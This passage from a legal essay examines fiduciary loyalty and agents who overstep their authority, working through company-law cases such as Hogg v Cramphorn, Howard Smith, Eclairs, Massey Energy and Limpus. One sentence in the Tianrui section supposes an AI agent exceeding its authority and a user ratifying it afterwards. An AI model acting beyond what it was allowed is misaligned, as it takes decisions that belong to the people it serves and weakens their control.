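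Mr Justice Buckley found two faults. The directors had no power to attach ten votes to a share, because the company's articles (its internal rules) gave each share one vote in a poll. They did have power to issue the shares, but they had used it to keep control of the company. According to the Privy Council in *Tianrui (International) Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd* (2024), both sides accepted that the directors had acted honestly and not for personal advantage. Buckley held that this did not justify the share issue. The shareholders had a right to decide certain things by majority, and directors could not use their power to issue shares to interfere with that right.

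He did not cancel the shares, though. A majority of shareholders could have approved the issue in advance, and then nobody could have complained that the directors were overriding the majority. So he adjourned the case to let the shareholders decide, after the trustees promised not to vote with the new shares. The shareholders approved the issue, and the trustees kept their shares with one vote each.

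### Finding the purpose of a power

Judges developed the proper purpose rule in eighteenth-century trust cases under the name "fraud on a power", which is misleading because the rule does not require fraud or even bad faith. Section 171 of the Companies Act 2006 now sets out the rule for British company directors. Lord Sumption gave the fullest modern account of it in the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015).

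A court first works out the purpose of the directors' power. The articles seldom specify it, so judges infer it from the wording of the power, its effects and the business context. The usual purpose of a power to issue shares is to raise capital. In *Tianrui*, the Privy Council accepted that there can be other legitimate purposes, but held that deliberately changing the balance of power between shareholders is not one of them.

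The court then asks what the directors were trying to achieve. This is a question about their state of mind, but a judge need not take their word for it. If they say the company needed money, he can look at how urgent the need was. He must also separate what they aimed at from what they merely foresaw. A director may know that a share issue will weaken a hostile shareholder, and be glad of it, without that being his reason for the issue.

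If directors use a power for a purpose outside those it was given for, the act is voidable, meaning it stands until someone entitled to challenge it has it set aside. This is true even if the directors thought they were helping the company, because the company's interest is, in Sumption's words, "an additional and not an alternative test".

Sumption distinguished abuse of a power from excess of power, which is doing something that the power does not cover. In *Hogg*, the ten votes were an excess and the share issue was an abuse. The property agent could commit an abuse too. Suppose the importer authorises her to sign "all documents" in its name so that she can complete the purchase, and she signs an objection to a rival's planning application because she thinks it will help the importer. The words cover the objection, but the importer did not give her the power for that purpose.

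For an ordinary agent the distinction may not matter much, because her actual authority already depends on what she could reasonably think the principal wanted. It matters more for directors, because they have very wide powers and shareholders generally cannot give them orders about how to use those powers.

### Directors who wanted the takeover

In *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council, the directors were trying to help a bidder. Two shareholders, Ampol and Bulkships, held about 55 per cent of a company called Millers. Ampol offered $2.27 a share for the rest, which the board unanimously considered too low. Howard Smith announced it would offer $2.50, but Ampol and Bulkships said they would not sell. In July 1972 the board, by a majority, issued 4.5 million new shares to Howard Smith at $2.30 each. This reduced Ampol and Bulkships' combined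 stake to 36.6 per cent and made Howard Smith's bid feasible.

Millers did need capital, and the issue raised over $10 million. Lawyers had advised the directors that they could properly issue shares only if the company needed capital, and the directors had matched the amount carefully to its needs. Four of them testified at a 28-day trial that raising capital was their only purpose. The trial judge, Street, did not believe them. The need was urgent but not yet critical, and Millers normally borrowed when it wanted money. He found that their primary purpose was to break up the majority, but that they had not sought personal gain and were not trying to keep their seats.

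The Privy Council upheld his order cancelling the shares. Lord Wilberforce said that a court should not second-guess directors' honest decisions about how to raise money, but that a share issue is not valid merely because the directors had no self-interest in it. Under the company's constitution, shareholders elect the directors and decide by majority whatever is not left to management. Directors who issue shares to create a new majority interfere with a part of the constitution separate from their own powers.

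### The suspended votes at JKX

JKX was a London-listed company with oil and gas interests mainly in Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 its directors believed that two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, who together held 39 per cent of the shares, were secretly working together to get control of the company cheaply. A public company may ask its shareholders whether they have agreements with one another, and JKX's articles allowed the board to suspend the votes of anyone whose answer it had reasonable cause to think false. Eclairs and Glengary denied having any agreement, but the board suspended their votes six days before the annual meeting.

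The two executives whom Eclairs wanted to remove took no part in that decision. Seven other directors made it, and the trial judge, Mann, found that four of them had mainly wanted to get the board's resolutions passed. Nobody challenged their sincerity, and Mann found that they "had in mind protecting the company full stop", but he still set the suspension aside.

The Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one, reasoning that the shareholders could have recovered their votes by telling the truth. The UK Supreme Court restored his decision. Sumption held that the power existed to obtain the information, to protect the company from making decisions without it, and to punish those who withheld it. A suspension might influence the vote, but the board could not impose one for that purpose. He noted that a board might reasonably but wrongly disbelieve a truthful answer, and that other shareholders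 who agreed with Eclairs would lose its support.

Briggs, the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, later explained the conflict rules by temptation in *Rukhadze*. In *Eclairs* he wrote of a different temptation. He thought directors "anxious to protect their company" from what its shareholders propose might find it very hard to resist interfering unless the courts made the consequences clear. English law therefore has a strict rule aimed partly at zeal. The rule forbids certain purposes, regardless of how zealous the directors were.

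### When directors have good and bad reasons

Directors often have several purposes at once, and the test in *Howard Smith* depends on which was the "substantial or primary purpose". Sumption thought this could not mean the purpose the directors felt most strongly about, because people whose reasons all support the same decision have no need to rank them. He preferred to ask whether they would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. If not, a court should set the decision aside, even if they cared more about the proper purpose. He drew this "but for" test from the Australian judge Dixon in *Mills v Mills* (1938).

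Only Lord Hodge fully agreed with Lord Sumption. Lord Mance, supported by Lord Neuberger, refused to decide the point because the court had heard no oral argument on it. He doubted that Wilberforce had meant what Sumption took him to mean, and thought directors would give equally self-serving evidence about what they would have done. It was also unclear whether they would have to show that the same decision was inevitable or only probable. Under the Act, directors must use their powers "only" for the right purposes, though some lawyers read "only" as "primarily". Lord Clarke was inclined to agree with Sumption but also left the matter for another case.

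The choice of test could have mattered to JKX. Mann thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes anyway if it had considered only the missing information. But the company had not argued this, and he would not let it do so at the end of the trial. The argument might have failed even on Sumption's test, since he said a proper purpose counts only if the directors actually had it in mind.

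Sumption added that the tolerance of mixed purposes perhaps does not extend to decisions influenced by dishonesty or the decision-maker's personal interest. This supports the narrow reading of loyalty. Courts may forgive an improper purpose that did not change the outcome, but in *Rukhadze* the Supreme Court refused to let a fiduciary keep a profit just because he could have earned it honestly.

### Was the wish to stay in control a rival interest?

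The directors of Cramphorn are awkward examples of selfless excess, because the Colonel ran a business his family had built and a new owner could have dismissed him. The headnote to *Hogg* describes the scheme's primary purpose as ensuring that the directors controlled the company. Under Lord Upjohn's test in *Boardman*, a reasonable person would surely have seen a real possibility of conflict between the Colonel's wish to keep his position and his duty to consider a sale fairly. In *Tianrui* the Privy Council grouped *Hogg* with cases in which directors had acted "in their self-interest or at least to preserve their own control".

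Directors' honest belief that they should stay in charge is also weak evidence that they should. Sumption remarked that a company's current management commonly believes this. The Colonel may have been sincere and still have had his judgement distorted in the way Valsan describes.

But that interest does not explain why the share issue was improper. In these cases, the courts looked at the purpose for which the directors used the power, whether or not they had something to gain. Millers' directors had no wish to keep their seats, and their share issue failed too. In *Mills v Mills*, the managing director of a family company supported a share issue that benefited him as a shareholder, and the High Court of Australia let it stand because nobody had proved an improper purpose.

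If a director's wish to keep his job were enough for a breach, almost every board that responded to an unwelcome bid would be in breach. The courts have not gone that far. Millers' board advised its shareholders to reject Ampol's offer, but Ampol's lawsuit attacked only the share issue.

Someone determined to find a rival interest in *Howard Smith* could say that the directors favoured a third party. They helped Howard Smith, and they helped the minority shareholders to sell at a better price, at the majority's expense. This is a fair point, and it makes *Eclairs* the cleaner case. The JKX directors were trying to benefit the company as a whole, and the two executives under direct attack had stood aside. (The meeting was also to vote on a report about the directors' pay, so even they were not perfectly disinterested.)

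### What the shareholders' approval cured

Ratification is the usual remedy for lack of authority, as when the importer approves a purchase at £530,000 after the event. Buckley's reason for letting the shareholders vote fits this. The directors had taken a decision that belonged to the shareholders, so the shareholders could adopt it. The Court of Appeal followed him in *Bamford v Bamford* (1970), where another board had issued shares to block a takeover and the shareholders had then approved the issue by a large majority.

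Shareholders' ability to ratify an act does not by itself prove that the fault was lack of authority, because a principal's informed consent can also cure a conflict of interest. The Privy Council said in *Tianrui* that the shareholders of a solvent company can unanimously ratify anything the company has the capacity to do. The trustees' undertaking is perhaps stronger evidence, because it covered only the new shares. The directors and their friends could apparently still vote their own 37,000 shares, which would be odd if Buckley had thought they had an interest to disclose. But English courts of the time often let directors vote as shareholders on their own conduct, so this evidence is modest.

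*Tianrui* also shows a limit on what a majority can approve. Tianrui held 28.16 per cent of a Chinese cement company, enough to block major changes, until the board issued new shares that reduced its holding to 21.85 per cent. Tianrui alleged that the directors had acted to give control to two competing shareholders. The Privy Council, assuming for the appeal that this was true, allowed Tianrui to sue, reasoning that a majority could hardly ratify a share issue meant to help that same majority oppress the minority. The vote in *Hogg* counted because the shareholders whose decision the directors had taken were free to refuse. A user who approves an AI agent's excess afterwards would also need to be free to refuse.

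### A limit on powers or a part of loyalty

Len Sealy, whose articles of the 1960s shaped the modern study of fiduciaries, and Sarah Worthington, his successor in the field at Cambridge, distinguish the limits on powers from the duty of loyalty. In *Four Questions on Fiduciaries* (2016), Worthington argues that these limits apply to everyone who holds a power over other people's affairs, fiduciary or not. In *Fiduciaries Then and Now* (2021), she criticises lawyers for conflating fiduciaries with other holders of powers.

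Sumption said in *Eclairs* that shareholders owe no loyalty to the company or its board, and within broad limits they may vote as selfishly as they like. Yet a majority may not use its votes to oppress the minority, and it may alter the articles only in a way that is consistent with the purpose of that power. Since these limits bind people who owe no loyalty, it is hard to see them as part of loyalty. The layout of the Companies Act also suggests that the two are separate. Section 171 is headed "Duty to act within powers", and the duty to avoid conflicts of interest is in section 175.

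On this view, the directors of Cramphorn were loyal but went beyond what their powers were for. The narrow reading of loyalty survives because the limit they broke lies outside that duty. Worthington adds that a fiduciary must always use his powers to advance the principal's interests, so serving himself is automatically an improper purpose. A self-serving director therefore breaks both rules, while a merely overzealous one breaks only the rule about purposes.

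Judges have used the word "fiduciary" less consistently. In *Eclairs* Sumption said that the limit comes from the "fiduciary character" of the power, and *Tianrui* repeatedly calls an improper share issue a breach of fiduciary duty. This is in tension with Millett's view in *Mothew* that the term covers only duties peculiar to fiduciaries. But a judge who calls a duty fiduciary is not necessarily calling it a duty of loyalty.

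Lionel Smith would say that a director who uses the power to issue shares to win a vote is disloyal, even if he gains nothing. His *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* rejects the "thin" view that prevails in Australia as a misunderstanding of fiduciary relationships. On his theory, the core of loyalty is the proper use of judgement on another's behalf, which includes using each power for the purposes for which the fiduciary holds it. The no-conflict rule protects that judgement, but he sees it as only part of loyalty.

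Valsan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Fiduciary Duties* (2012), which Smith supervised, offers a way to apply this. A court can decide objectively which considerations are relevant to a decision, but it should leave their weight to the fiduciary. When Millers' directors decided whether to issue shares, the company's need for cash was relevant, and the directors were the ones to judge how pressing that need was. Whether Ampol ought to keep its majority was irrelevant, however strongly they felt about it.

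If Smith is right, loyalty forbids some excessive service but not all of it. The property agent who weighs the cost of the investigators and still overspends has been careless but not disloyal. The agent who bribes the port official with her own money may not have used any of the importer's powers, so Smith's theory would need a further step to show that she was disloyal.

*Hogg* is also a harder case for Smith than it first appears. The directors used their judgement on the company's behalf, and they may have been right about Baxter. Their mistake was to decide a question that belonged to others. That can be called disloyalty to the company, but "lack of authority" describes it at least as well and explains why the shareholders' approval put it right.

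The remedies do not settle the dispute either. In all three cases the claimants wanted the court to undo what the directors had done, and nobody asked for the directors' pay or profits. Andrew Gold, an American law professor, doubts that any single theory can settle it. In *The Loyalties of Fiduciary Law* (2013), he argues that the law contains counter-examples to each leading account of loyalty, including those based on avoiding conflicts and on pursuing what the fiduciary believes to be the beneficiary's best interests. *Hogg* is a problem for the best-interests account because the directors did what they believed was best for the company and still broke their duty. It is a problem for the conflict account only if that duty was one of loyalty.

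## Massey Energy: breaking the law for a company's profit

The courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, have rejected the narrow reading of loyalty. They regard a director who knowingly makes his company break the law as disloyal to it, even if he wanted only the company to gain. They usually cite *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), an opinion Leo Strine wrote as a vice chancellor of the Delaware Court of Chancery after a mine explosion killed 29 people.

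### The mine and the merger

Massey Energy was the biggest coal producer in Central Appalachia, and Don Blankenship ran it from 2000 to 2010. In an October 2005 memo, he told the superintendents of his underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". His examples included building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. He wrote that the memo was necessary because people seemed not to understand that "the coal pays the bills". A week later he wrote again that he did not consider safety secondary.

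The company's record suggested otherwise. A fire at its Aracoma mine killed two men in 2006, and Massey pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges, most for wilfully violating safety standards. It agreed to pay $20 million to settle a federal claim that it had broken its water-pollution permits 4,500 times. A jury awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey had fired him for reporting violations.

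The explosion happened on 5 April 2010 at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Shareholders sued the directors and managers on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Massey. They alleged that Blankenship had knowingly broken safety law to cut costs and raise output, and that the independent directors had made little real effort to supervise him. The shareholders wanted the defendants to repay what the disaster had cost the company in fines, settlements and lost profits.

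Strine never tried these allegations. In January 2011 Massey agreed to merge with a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, which would acquire the claims along with the rest of the company. The shareholders asked Strine to stop the merger because the board had obtained nothing for the claims. Their expert estimated the sum at stake at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Strine refused on 31 May, the day before the shareholders were due to vote. He said that the expert had measured all the damage from the disaster, and that a lawsuit against a few individuals could recover only a fraction of it.

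To judge what the claims were worth, Strine had to ask how strong they were, and his remarks on loyalty come from that part of the opinion. He thought the claims would survive a motion to dismiss but would not guess who would win at trial. Nobody ever found out. The merger went through, and the case stood still for five years. In 2017 the Delaware Court of Chancery's later ruling in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* ended it, because shareholders who had given up their Massey shares in the merger could no longer sue for Massey. (A federal jury had by then convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he spent a year in prison.)

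Massey Energy is the leading case on disloyal law-breaking, but no court found anyone disloyal in it. Its authority therefore depends on the quality of its reasoning and on the earlier decisions it relies on.

### Lawful business by lawful acts

Strine began with Delaware's corporation statute, which lets people form a company for any "lawful business" and state in its charter, the founding document, that its purpose is any "lawful act or activity". Directors can choose among many ways of making money, but only lawful ones. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", Strine wrote, and so a fiduciary "cannot be loyal" to a Delaware company by knowingly making it break the law for profit. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until they succeed, they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

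This argument does not depend on a rival interest. Strine observed that independent directors have less reason than managers to put profit ahead of the law. That would have been close to a complete defence for them if disloyalty required a rival interest, but he treated it only as a reason the shareholders would find it hard to prove what those directors had known and intended.

The law professor Melvin Eisenberg argued in 2006 that a director can act loyally towards a company while consciously making it break the law. He thought that a separate duty of good faith should make such directors liable. Strine called this kind of argument a "straw man" because it ignored the limits in the charter. Both men thought the director was liable and disagreed only about which duty he had broken.

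It is somewhat odd to call the wrong in *Massey* a betrayal of the company. As Strine pointed out, mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey or its shareholders. The people worst hurt were outside the fiduciary relationship and had claims of their own. A successful shareholder suit would have paid the company, which by the shareholders' own account had been cutting corners for profit.

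### How good faith became part of loyalty

Strine had been working towards this position for years. In *Guttman v. Huang* (2003), he wrote that a director cannot act loyally by making the company break the law. A year later, in *Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm*, he considered allegations that directors had bribed officials to get government permits. He held that if they had, they had breached their duty of loyalty, even if they believed the bribes would be profitable. The case closely resembles that of the property agent who pays the port official so that the importer's bid wins. Under the reasoning in *Metro*, she would be disloyal despite her devotion to the importer.

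These were trial court decisions, and the Delaware Supreme Court had not yet settled where good faith belonged among directors' duties. The question had become important because of section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law, enacted in 1986. It lets a company adopt an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith" or a knowing violation of law. Most large companies adopted such clauses, and shareholders who could no longer collect damages for carelessness began to allege bad faith.

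In the *Disney* case of June 2006, shareholders challenged a severance package of roughly $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had been the company's president for 14 months. They lost, but the Delaware Supreme Court gave three examples of bad faith: a director intentionally pursues some aim other than the company's welfare, intends to break the law, or deliberately ignores a duty he knows he has. Because the court listed intended law-breaking separately from pursuing other aims, a director can apparently act in bad faith even while trying to enrich the company. The court left open whether bad faith was a separate ground of liability.

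*Stone v. Ritter* answered that question five months later. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, and shareholders blamed the directors for poor supervision. The shareholders lost too, but the court held that the duty to act in good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, and that directors can breach the duty of loyalty without a financial or similar conflict of interest. Directors who knowingly neglect their duty to supervise are disloyal, whether or not they gain by it.

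*Stone* directly contradicts the narrow reading, and it carries more weight than *Massey* because the state's highest court decided it. The specific rule about law-breaking for profit owes a great deal to Strine, who wrote *Guttman*, *Metro* and *Massey*, as well as *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), which says that directors have no discretion to make a company act unlawfully. He was also the lead author of *Loyalty's Core Demand*, a 2010 article that his *Massey* opinion cites several times. But the rule is more than his personal theory, since *Disney* also supports it and other Delaware judges continue to cite *Massey*.

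### Loyalty that does harm

Andrew Gold has given this rule its fullest theoretical defence. In *Pernicious Loyalty* he considers loyalty that is generally valuable but harmful in a particular case. He borrows an example from Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, in which a timber company can make more money by cutting down whole forests, which is legal but environmentally irresponsible. Directors who order the cutting out of loyalty to the shareholders are doing what we usually want directors to do, but the result is bad.

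Gold thinks the problem comes from loyalty's tenacity. Loyalty is valuable because it persists through changing circumstances, so it also persists when it should give way. Friends handle this fairly well. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a good friend agrees at once to help you move to a new apartment, but if you ask for help moving a body, he becomes alarmed and starts to think about right and wrong. Gold doubts that courts could require fiduciaries to behave like this. People become alarmed at different points, and a judge who already knows how badly things turned out will tend to think the fiduciary should have become alarmed sooner.

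Courts can also leave the duty unchanged but enforce it less strictly. American judges rarely second-guess directors' honest business decisions, so a board will probably escape liability whether it spares the forest at some cost to profits or cuts it down. Directors who feel bound to maximise profit will therefore go on doing so.

That leaves legal limits, which Gold divides into external and internal ones. An external limit comes from outside the duty of loyalty. A statute against pollution, for instance, binds everyone, including directors, whatever the directors owe their shareholders. An internal limit is part of what loyalty requires. Gold's example of a breach is an agent who does what she thinks best for her principal while disregarding preferences she knows he has. If Gold is right, the property agent who pays £530,000 may be disloyal after all, provided she knew that the importer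 really meant its limit of £500,000.

Gold takes seriously the costs of any limit. The most important is that a fiduciary who may hold back whenever full service seems harmful can use this freedom as an excuse to do what he wanted to do anyway. Gold cites the judge Frank Easterbrook and the law professor Daniel Fischel, who warned that a manager with two masters is not really accountable to either. Limits can also damage relationships that depend on trust, since clients may tell a lawyer less if he might weigh their interests against society's. And they can be hard on fiduciaries themselves, as when the law forbids a guardian who is also a parent from doing something she feels she owes her child.

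For these reasons Gold prefers narrow prohibitions to a general rule that fiduciaries must be "reasonably loyal". He thinks the Delaware rule is a good candidate for such a prohibition. It affects only one kind of decision, and it gives an opportunistic director little to exploit, because a director who must obey the law is not choosing between shareholders and his own idea of the public good.

### Why put the limit inside loyalty?

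Gold needs to explain why a director who breaks mine safety law is also disloyal. Part of his explanation is that calling the director disloyal fits how people understand loyalty. Being loyal can mean advancing someone's interests, but it can also mean being true to them, which includes keeping one's word. Delaware's courts regard directors who lie to shareholders as disloyal, even if the lie benefits the shareholders. Gold regards the charter as a similar commitment, in which directors undertake to run a lawful business, so they break faith with the company when they knowingly run an unlawful one.

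Gold finds support in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who remarked that there would be something unnerving about a friend who would steal a kidney for you. Such a person respects others only so far as he is fond of them, so your own rights would depend on his continuing to like you. Scanlon concludes that real friendship involves recognizing that the friend has moral standing of his own, as strangers do. Gold infers that friendship itself limits what one may do for a friend, and that fiduciary relationships may contain such limits even where no charter states them.

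Gold, in *The Import of Internal Limits on Fiduciary Loyalty*, adds several practical reasons for treating limits as part of the duty of loyalty. Fiduciaries may obey a limit more readily if they see it as part of being loyal. Judges may reason differently about a limit that belongs to the duty than about one imposed from outside, and may sometimes reach different results. Even when the results are the same, one duty with built-in limits may be simpler for courts to apply, and easier for fiduciaries and beneficiaries to understand, than a duty with a separate set of exceptions.

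The point about obedience is the most persuasive of these, particularly for zealous agents. A manager who breaks the law for his company may already have decided that the law matters less than the company. Reminding him again that he is breaking the law will not sway him much, but telling him that he is betraying the company might. Gold offers this only as a possibility, though, and gives no evidence that directors behave better in Delaware than in places that use a different label.

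The kidney example is less convincing. The thief is a bad person, and most people would not want him as a friend, but he might be perfectly loyal and lack other virtues. Gold admits at the start of *Pernicious Loyalty* that a loyal member of the mob can be "quite loyal indeed". If the mobster's crimes for his boss do not make him disloyal, we need to know why a director's crimes for his company make him disloyal.

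Gold's best answer is that directors, unlike mobsters, promise through the charter to obey the law. But shareholders can normally release directors from a promise made to them. Suppose every Massey shareholder had known about the safety violations and wanted them to continue. No shareholder would then have objected to the broken promise, but the violations would still have been illegal, and no shareholder vote could have authorised them. The charter's restriction to lawful business therefore seems to get its force more from the state that imposed it than from any promise between directors and shareholders.

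### Obedience under the name of loyalty

Some American scholars therefore prefer to speak of a duty of obedience, meaning a duty to keep a company within its charter and the law, not an agent's duty to follow her principal's instructions. Alan Palmiter called it "the forgotten duty" in the title of a 2010 article, and in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) Elizabeth Pollman connected Delaware's good-faith cases with the aim of making companies obey the law. On this view, Delaware judges enforce an old duty of obedience but call it loyalty, and the narrow reading of loyalty is correct.

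One way to test this is to compare a *Massey* claim with the two English wrongs that *Boardman* and *AIB* illustrate:

| | Secret profit (*Boardman*) | Acting without authority (*AIB*) | Knowing law-breaking (*Massey*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Does honesty defeat the claim?** | No | No | Yes, if the director believed he was acting lawfully |
| **What must the wrongdoer pay?** | His gain | The principal's loss | The company's loss |
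| **Can the principal approve the act?** | Yes, with informed consent | Yes, by ratifying it | No |

The remedies support the obedience reading. Massey's shareholders wanted compensation for what the explosion had cost the company, much as the bank in *AIB* wanted compensation for its loss. The typical remedy for disloyalty is to strip the wrongdoer of his gains, which does little against someone who made none. It is also unclear what shareholders could recover if the law-breaking was profitable. Gold mentions a delivery company that parks illegally to save time. If the fines are less than the value of the time saved, the company has no obvious loss. Boardman, by contrast, had to pay even though the trust had profited.

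Calling deliberate law-breaking disloyal does not affect whether a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for it. Section 102(b)(7) rules out excusing disloyalty, but it separately rules out excusing bad faith and knowing violations of law. A director who deliberately broke safety law would have to pay even if every judge in Delaware adopted the narrow reading. The separate mention might suggest that the legislature did not regard law-breaking as disloyal, but that inference is weak because the same list separately mentions improper personal benefits, which are disloyal on anybody's view.

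Both sides find it harder to explain what a claimant must prove. A claim like the one in *Massey* fails if the directors honestly believed that they were trying to run the mines lawfully, however badly they went about it. The shareholders must show that each director knew he was failing in his duty. This makes the wrong very different from a breach of the no-conflict rule, for which Boardman was liable despite his honesty. But the solicitors in *AIB* were honest too, and they were liable for exceeding their authority without knowing it. If Delaware were simply enforcing obedience, one would expect ignorance to be a poor defence there as well.

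The knowledge requirement fits Gold's theory better, since nobody breaks faith by accident. It may also exist for the more ordinary reason that large companies constantly break some regulation, and few people would agree to be directors if they had to pay personally for each honest mistake.

On balance, the obedience reading explains more, especially why shareholders cannot consent to the wrong, but the Delaware Supreme Court has said otherwise. Defenders of the narrow reading must argue that *Stone* imposed the right liability but assigned it to the wrong duty. That is a respectable academic argument, though it would not help a director in a Delaware court.

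### Overdraft fees and production targets

Recent decisions show how little conduct the rule covers. In *Brewer v. Turner*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a shareholder of Regions, an American bank, sued over $191 million that the bank had paid under a 2022 settlement with its regulator for charging illegal overdraft fees. According to the regulator, Regions kept charging the fees while it looked for a way to replace the revenue. The shareholder alleged that the directors had failed in their supervision and that they had knowingly pursued illegal profit, as in *Massey* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In September 2025 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick allowed the suit to continue on the ground that the directors had probably ignored warnings, or "red flags", so her ruling did not depend on the more serious accusation that they had knowingly pursued illegal profit.

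Boeing's shareholders had less success. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. The shareholders alleged, among other things, that the board had approved production targets the company could not meet safely and legally. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026.

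The board knew that the targets carried risks, because managers had told it about an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from a supplier and work done out of sequence. But in Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's view, the shareholders had not alleged that the targets themselves broke any law. How many aircraft to build each month is a business decision, and courts presume that directors make such decisions in good faith. The managers had also postponed one target, of 38 aircraft a month, from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023, which did not suggest indifference to the risks. She said *Massey* was different because its facts were extreme. The shareholders there had alleged that managers openly defied their regulators and chose to put miners at risk.

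Zurn relied on a distinction between business risk and legal risk. She quoted an earlier Delaware decision in which business risks are "shades of gray" and legal compliance is "black and white". The distinction explains why directors may take large and even foolish business risks as long as they do not knowingly break the law. But it is too simple, since many regulations are vague and Massey itself contested about a third of its safety citations. Yim, Cohen and Weiden of Fried Frank, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think the ruling may have made it even harder to hold directors liable for poor oversight.

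The shareholders also pointed out that Boeing's directors and officers had received millions in incentive pay tied partly to the production targets. This pay came from Boeing, unlike the gambler's $5,000 for the jockey, which came secretly from an outsider, though a defender of the narrow reading might see a similar rival interest in it. The shareholders conceded that their claim to recover the pay would fail if the directors had not otherwise broken their duty, and it failed.

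Of the three kinds of excessive means, Delaware treats only unlawful acts as disloyal in this way, and only when the fiduciary knows they are unlawful. Elhauge's timber company may therefore clear its forests. *Massey* does not cover the £45,000 that the property agent spends on investigators, or the purchase at £530,000, which is unauthorised but not illegal. The rule covers only the bribe to the port official, and even then it would apply more clearly to the importer's directors, had they approved the payment, than to the agent. Strine's argument starts from a company's charter. If the agent were buying the warehouse for a private individual, there would be no charter, and calling her disloyal would require Gold's broader claim that loyalty never includes committing crimes for a principal.

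## Limpus: an employee whose eagerness injured outsiders

A court could decide claims by the families of the miners killed at Upper Big Branch without asking whether Don Blankenship had been loyal to Massey. Excessive service often hurts people other than the principal and agent, and the law protects them partly by making the principal pay. The classic English case, Limpus, concerns a bus driver.

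### Across the path of a rival bus

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, which the Court of Exchequer Chamber decided in 1862, a driver for the London General pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of another company's bus to hinder it, and caused an accident. His employer had forbidden this in writing, on a card it gave its drivers, which said they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus".

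At the trial Baron Martin told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had blocked the other bus for his employer's purposes, but not if he had done it for some purpose of his own. The jury found for the plaintiff, and the higher court agreed that the company had to pay.

The London General would have escaped liability if its driver had acted from a selfish motive, such as a private grudge. The plaintiff could then have sued only the driver, who presumably had little money.

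Lawyers call the company's responsibility vicarious liability. Section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement states the general rule that an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or assault) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. The employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, and the employee remains liable as well.

The scope of a person's employment is wider than his actual authority. Because of the card, the driver had no authority to obstruct anyone, and he breached his duty to the company by doing so. But he was still driving its bus on its business, so the plaintiff could recover from the company. The U.S. Supreme Court had taken the same approach a decade earlier, holding a railway liable after its locomotive driver hit another train on a track he had orders to keep off.

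The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned in *Philadelphia, Wilmington, & Baltimore R. v. Brannen* (1886) that such orders should be disregarded because outsiders can see what kind of work an employee does but cannot know what his employer has secretly told him. An employer might also print a prohibition and then quietly benefit when employees ignore it. In *Green v The London General Omnibus Company (Limited)*, three years before *Limpus*, a competitor had accused the same company of using its servants to obstruct him in his trade, and the court held that a company could be liable for deliberate wrongs of that kind. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company's card was a sincere reform or an easy precaution.

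Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* gives a broader reason. Agency law lets people act through others, and she argues that it also prevents them from using others to escape the consequences of their choices. A bus company that collects the extra fares its eager drivers win should also pay for the accidents they cause in winning them.

But an employee's eagerness alone does not make the employer liable. Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the judges in *Limpus*, imagined a footman who takes charge of the horses because he thinks driving the coach would help his master. The master would not have to pay for the damage, because driving is not part of a footman's job. The bus driver in *Limpus* was doing his own job, though in a way his employer had forbidden.

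### "Any purpose of the employer"

The modern American test is in section 7.07 of the Restatement. An employee acts within the scope of employment when he does work his employer assigned or engages in conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that he does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer".

The word "any" covers most cases of mixed motives. A driver who wants to win fares for his company and also enjoys humiliating a rival is still acting within his employment. The 1958 Restatement similarly required that the employee be moved "at least in part" by a purpose to serve the employer, although it excluded acts in which that purpose played too small a role. The official comments to section 7.07 add that disregarding instructions does not by itself take an act outside the employment, so *Limpus* would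 be decided the same way today.

The harmful act itself does not have to help the employer either. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a junior manager at a fast-food restaurant is dealing with a customer's complaint. The customer swears at him, and he slams his fist into a stack of plastic trays, one of which injures the customer. This did not help the restaurant, but the manager did it while handling the complaint, which was his job, so the restaurant is liable. The restaurant would not be liable if the manager followed the customer into the car park and assaulted him over a personal insult.

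In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (Horton, 2024), Maine's highest court applied the test. Two women had bought iced coffee at a McDonald's drive-through in Portland, and an employee annoyed one of them by refusing her a cup of ice unless she drove round again. When she later called out to him in the car park, as he walked back from delivering food to another car, he swore at both women and used a racial slur. He was on duty, but the court held that the restaurant's owner was not liable because the employee had not been trying to serve the owner.

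Horton gave weight to the owner's "zero-tolerance" policy on discrimination, its training, and its dismissal of the man within a week. In the Maine case, the policy was evidence about motive. Racial abuse of customers does a restaurant no good, and if the owner punishes it, an employee can hardly suppose that he is helping. A written ban did not protect the company in *Limpus*, but there the driver could still suppose he was helping, since blocking a rival bus may bring in fares whether or not the company forbids it.

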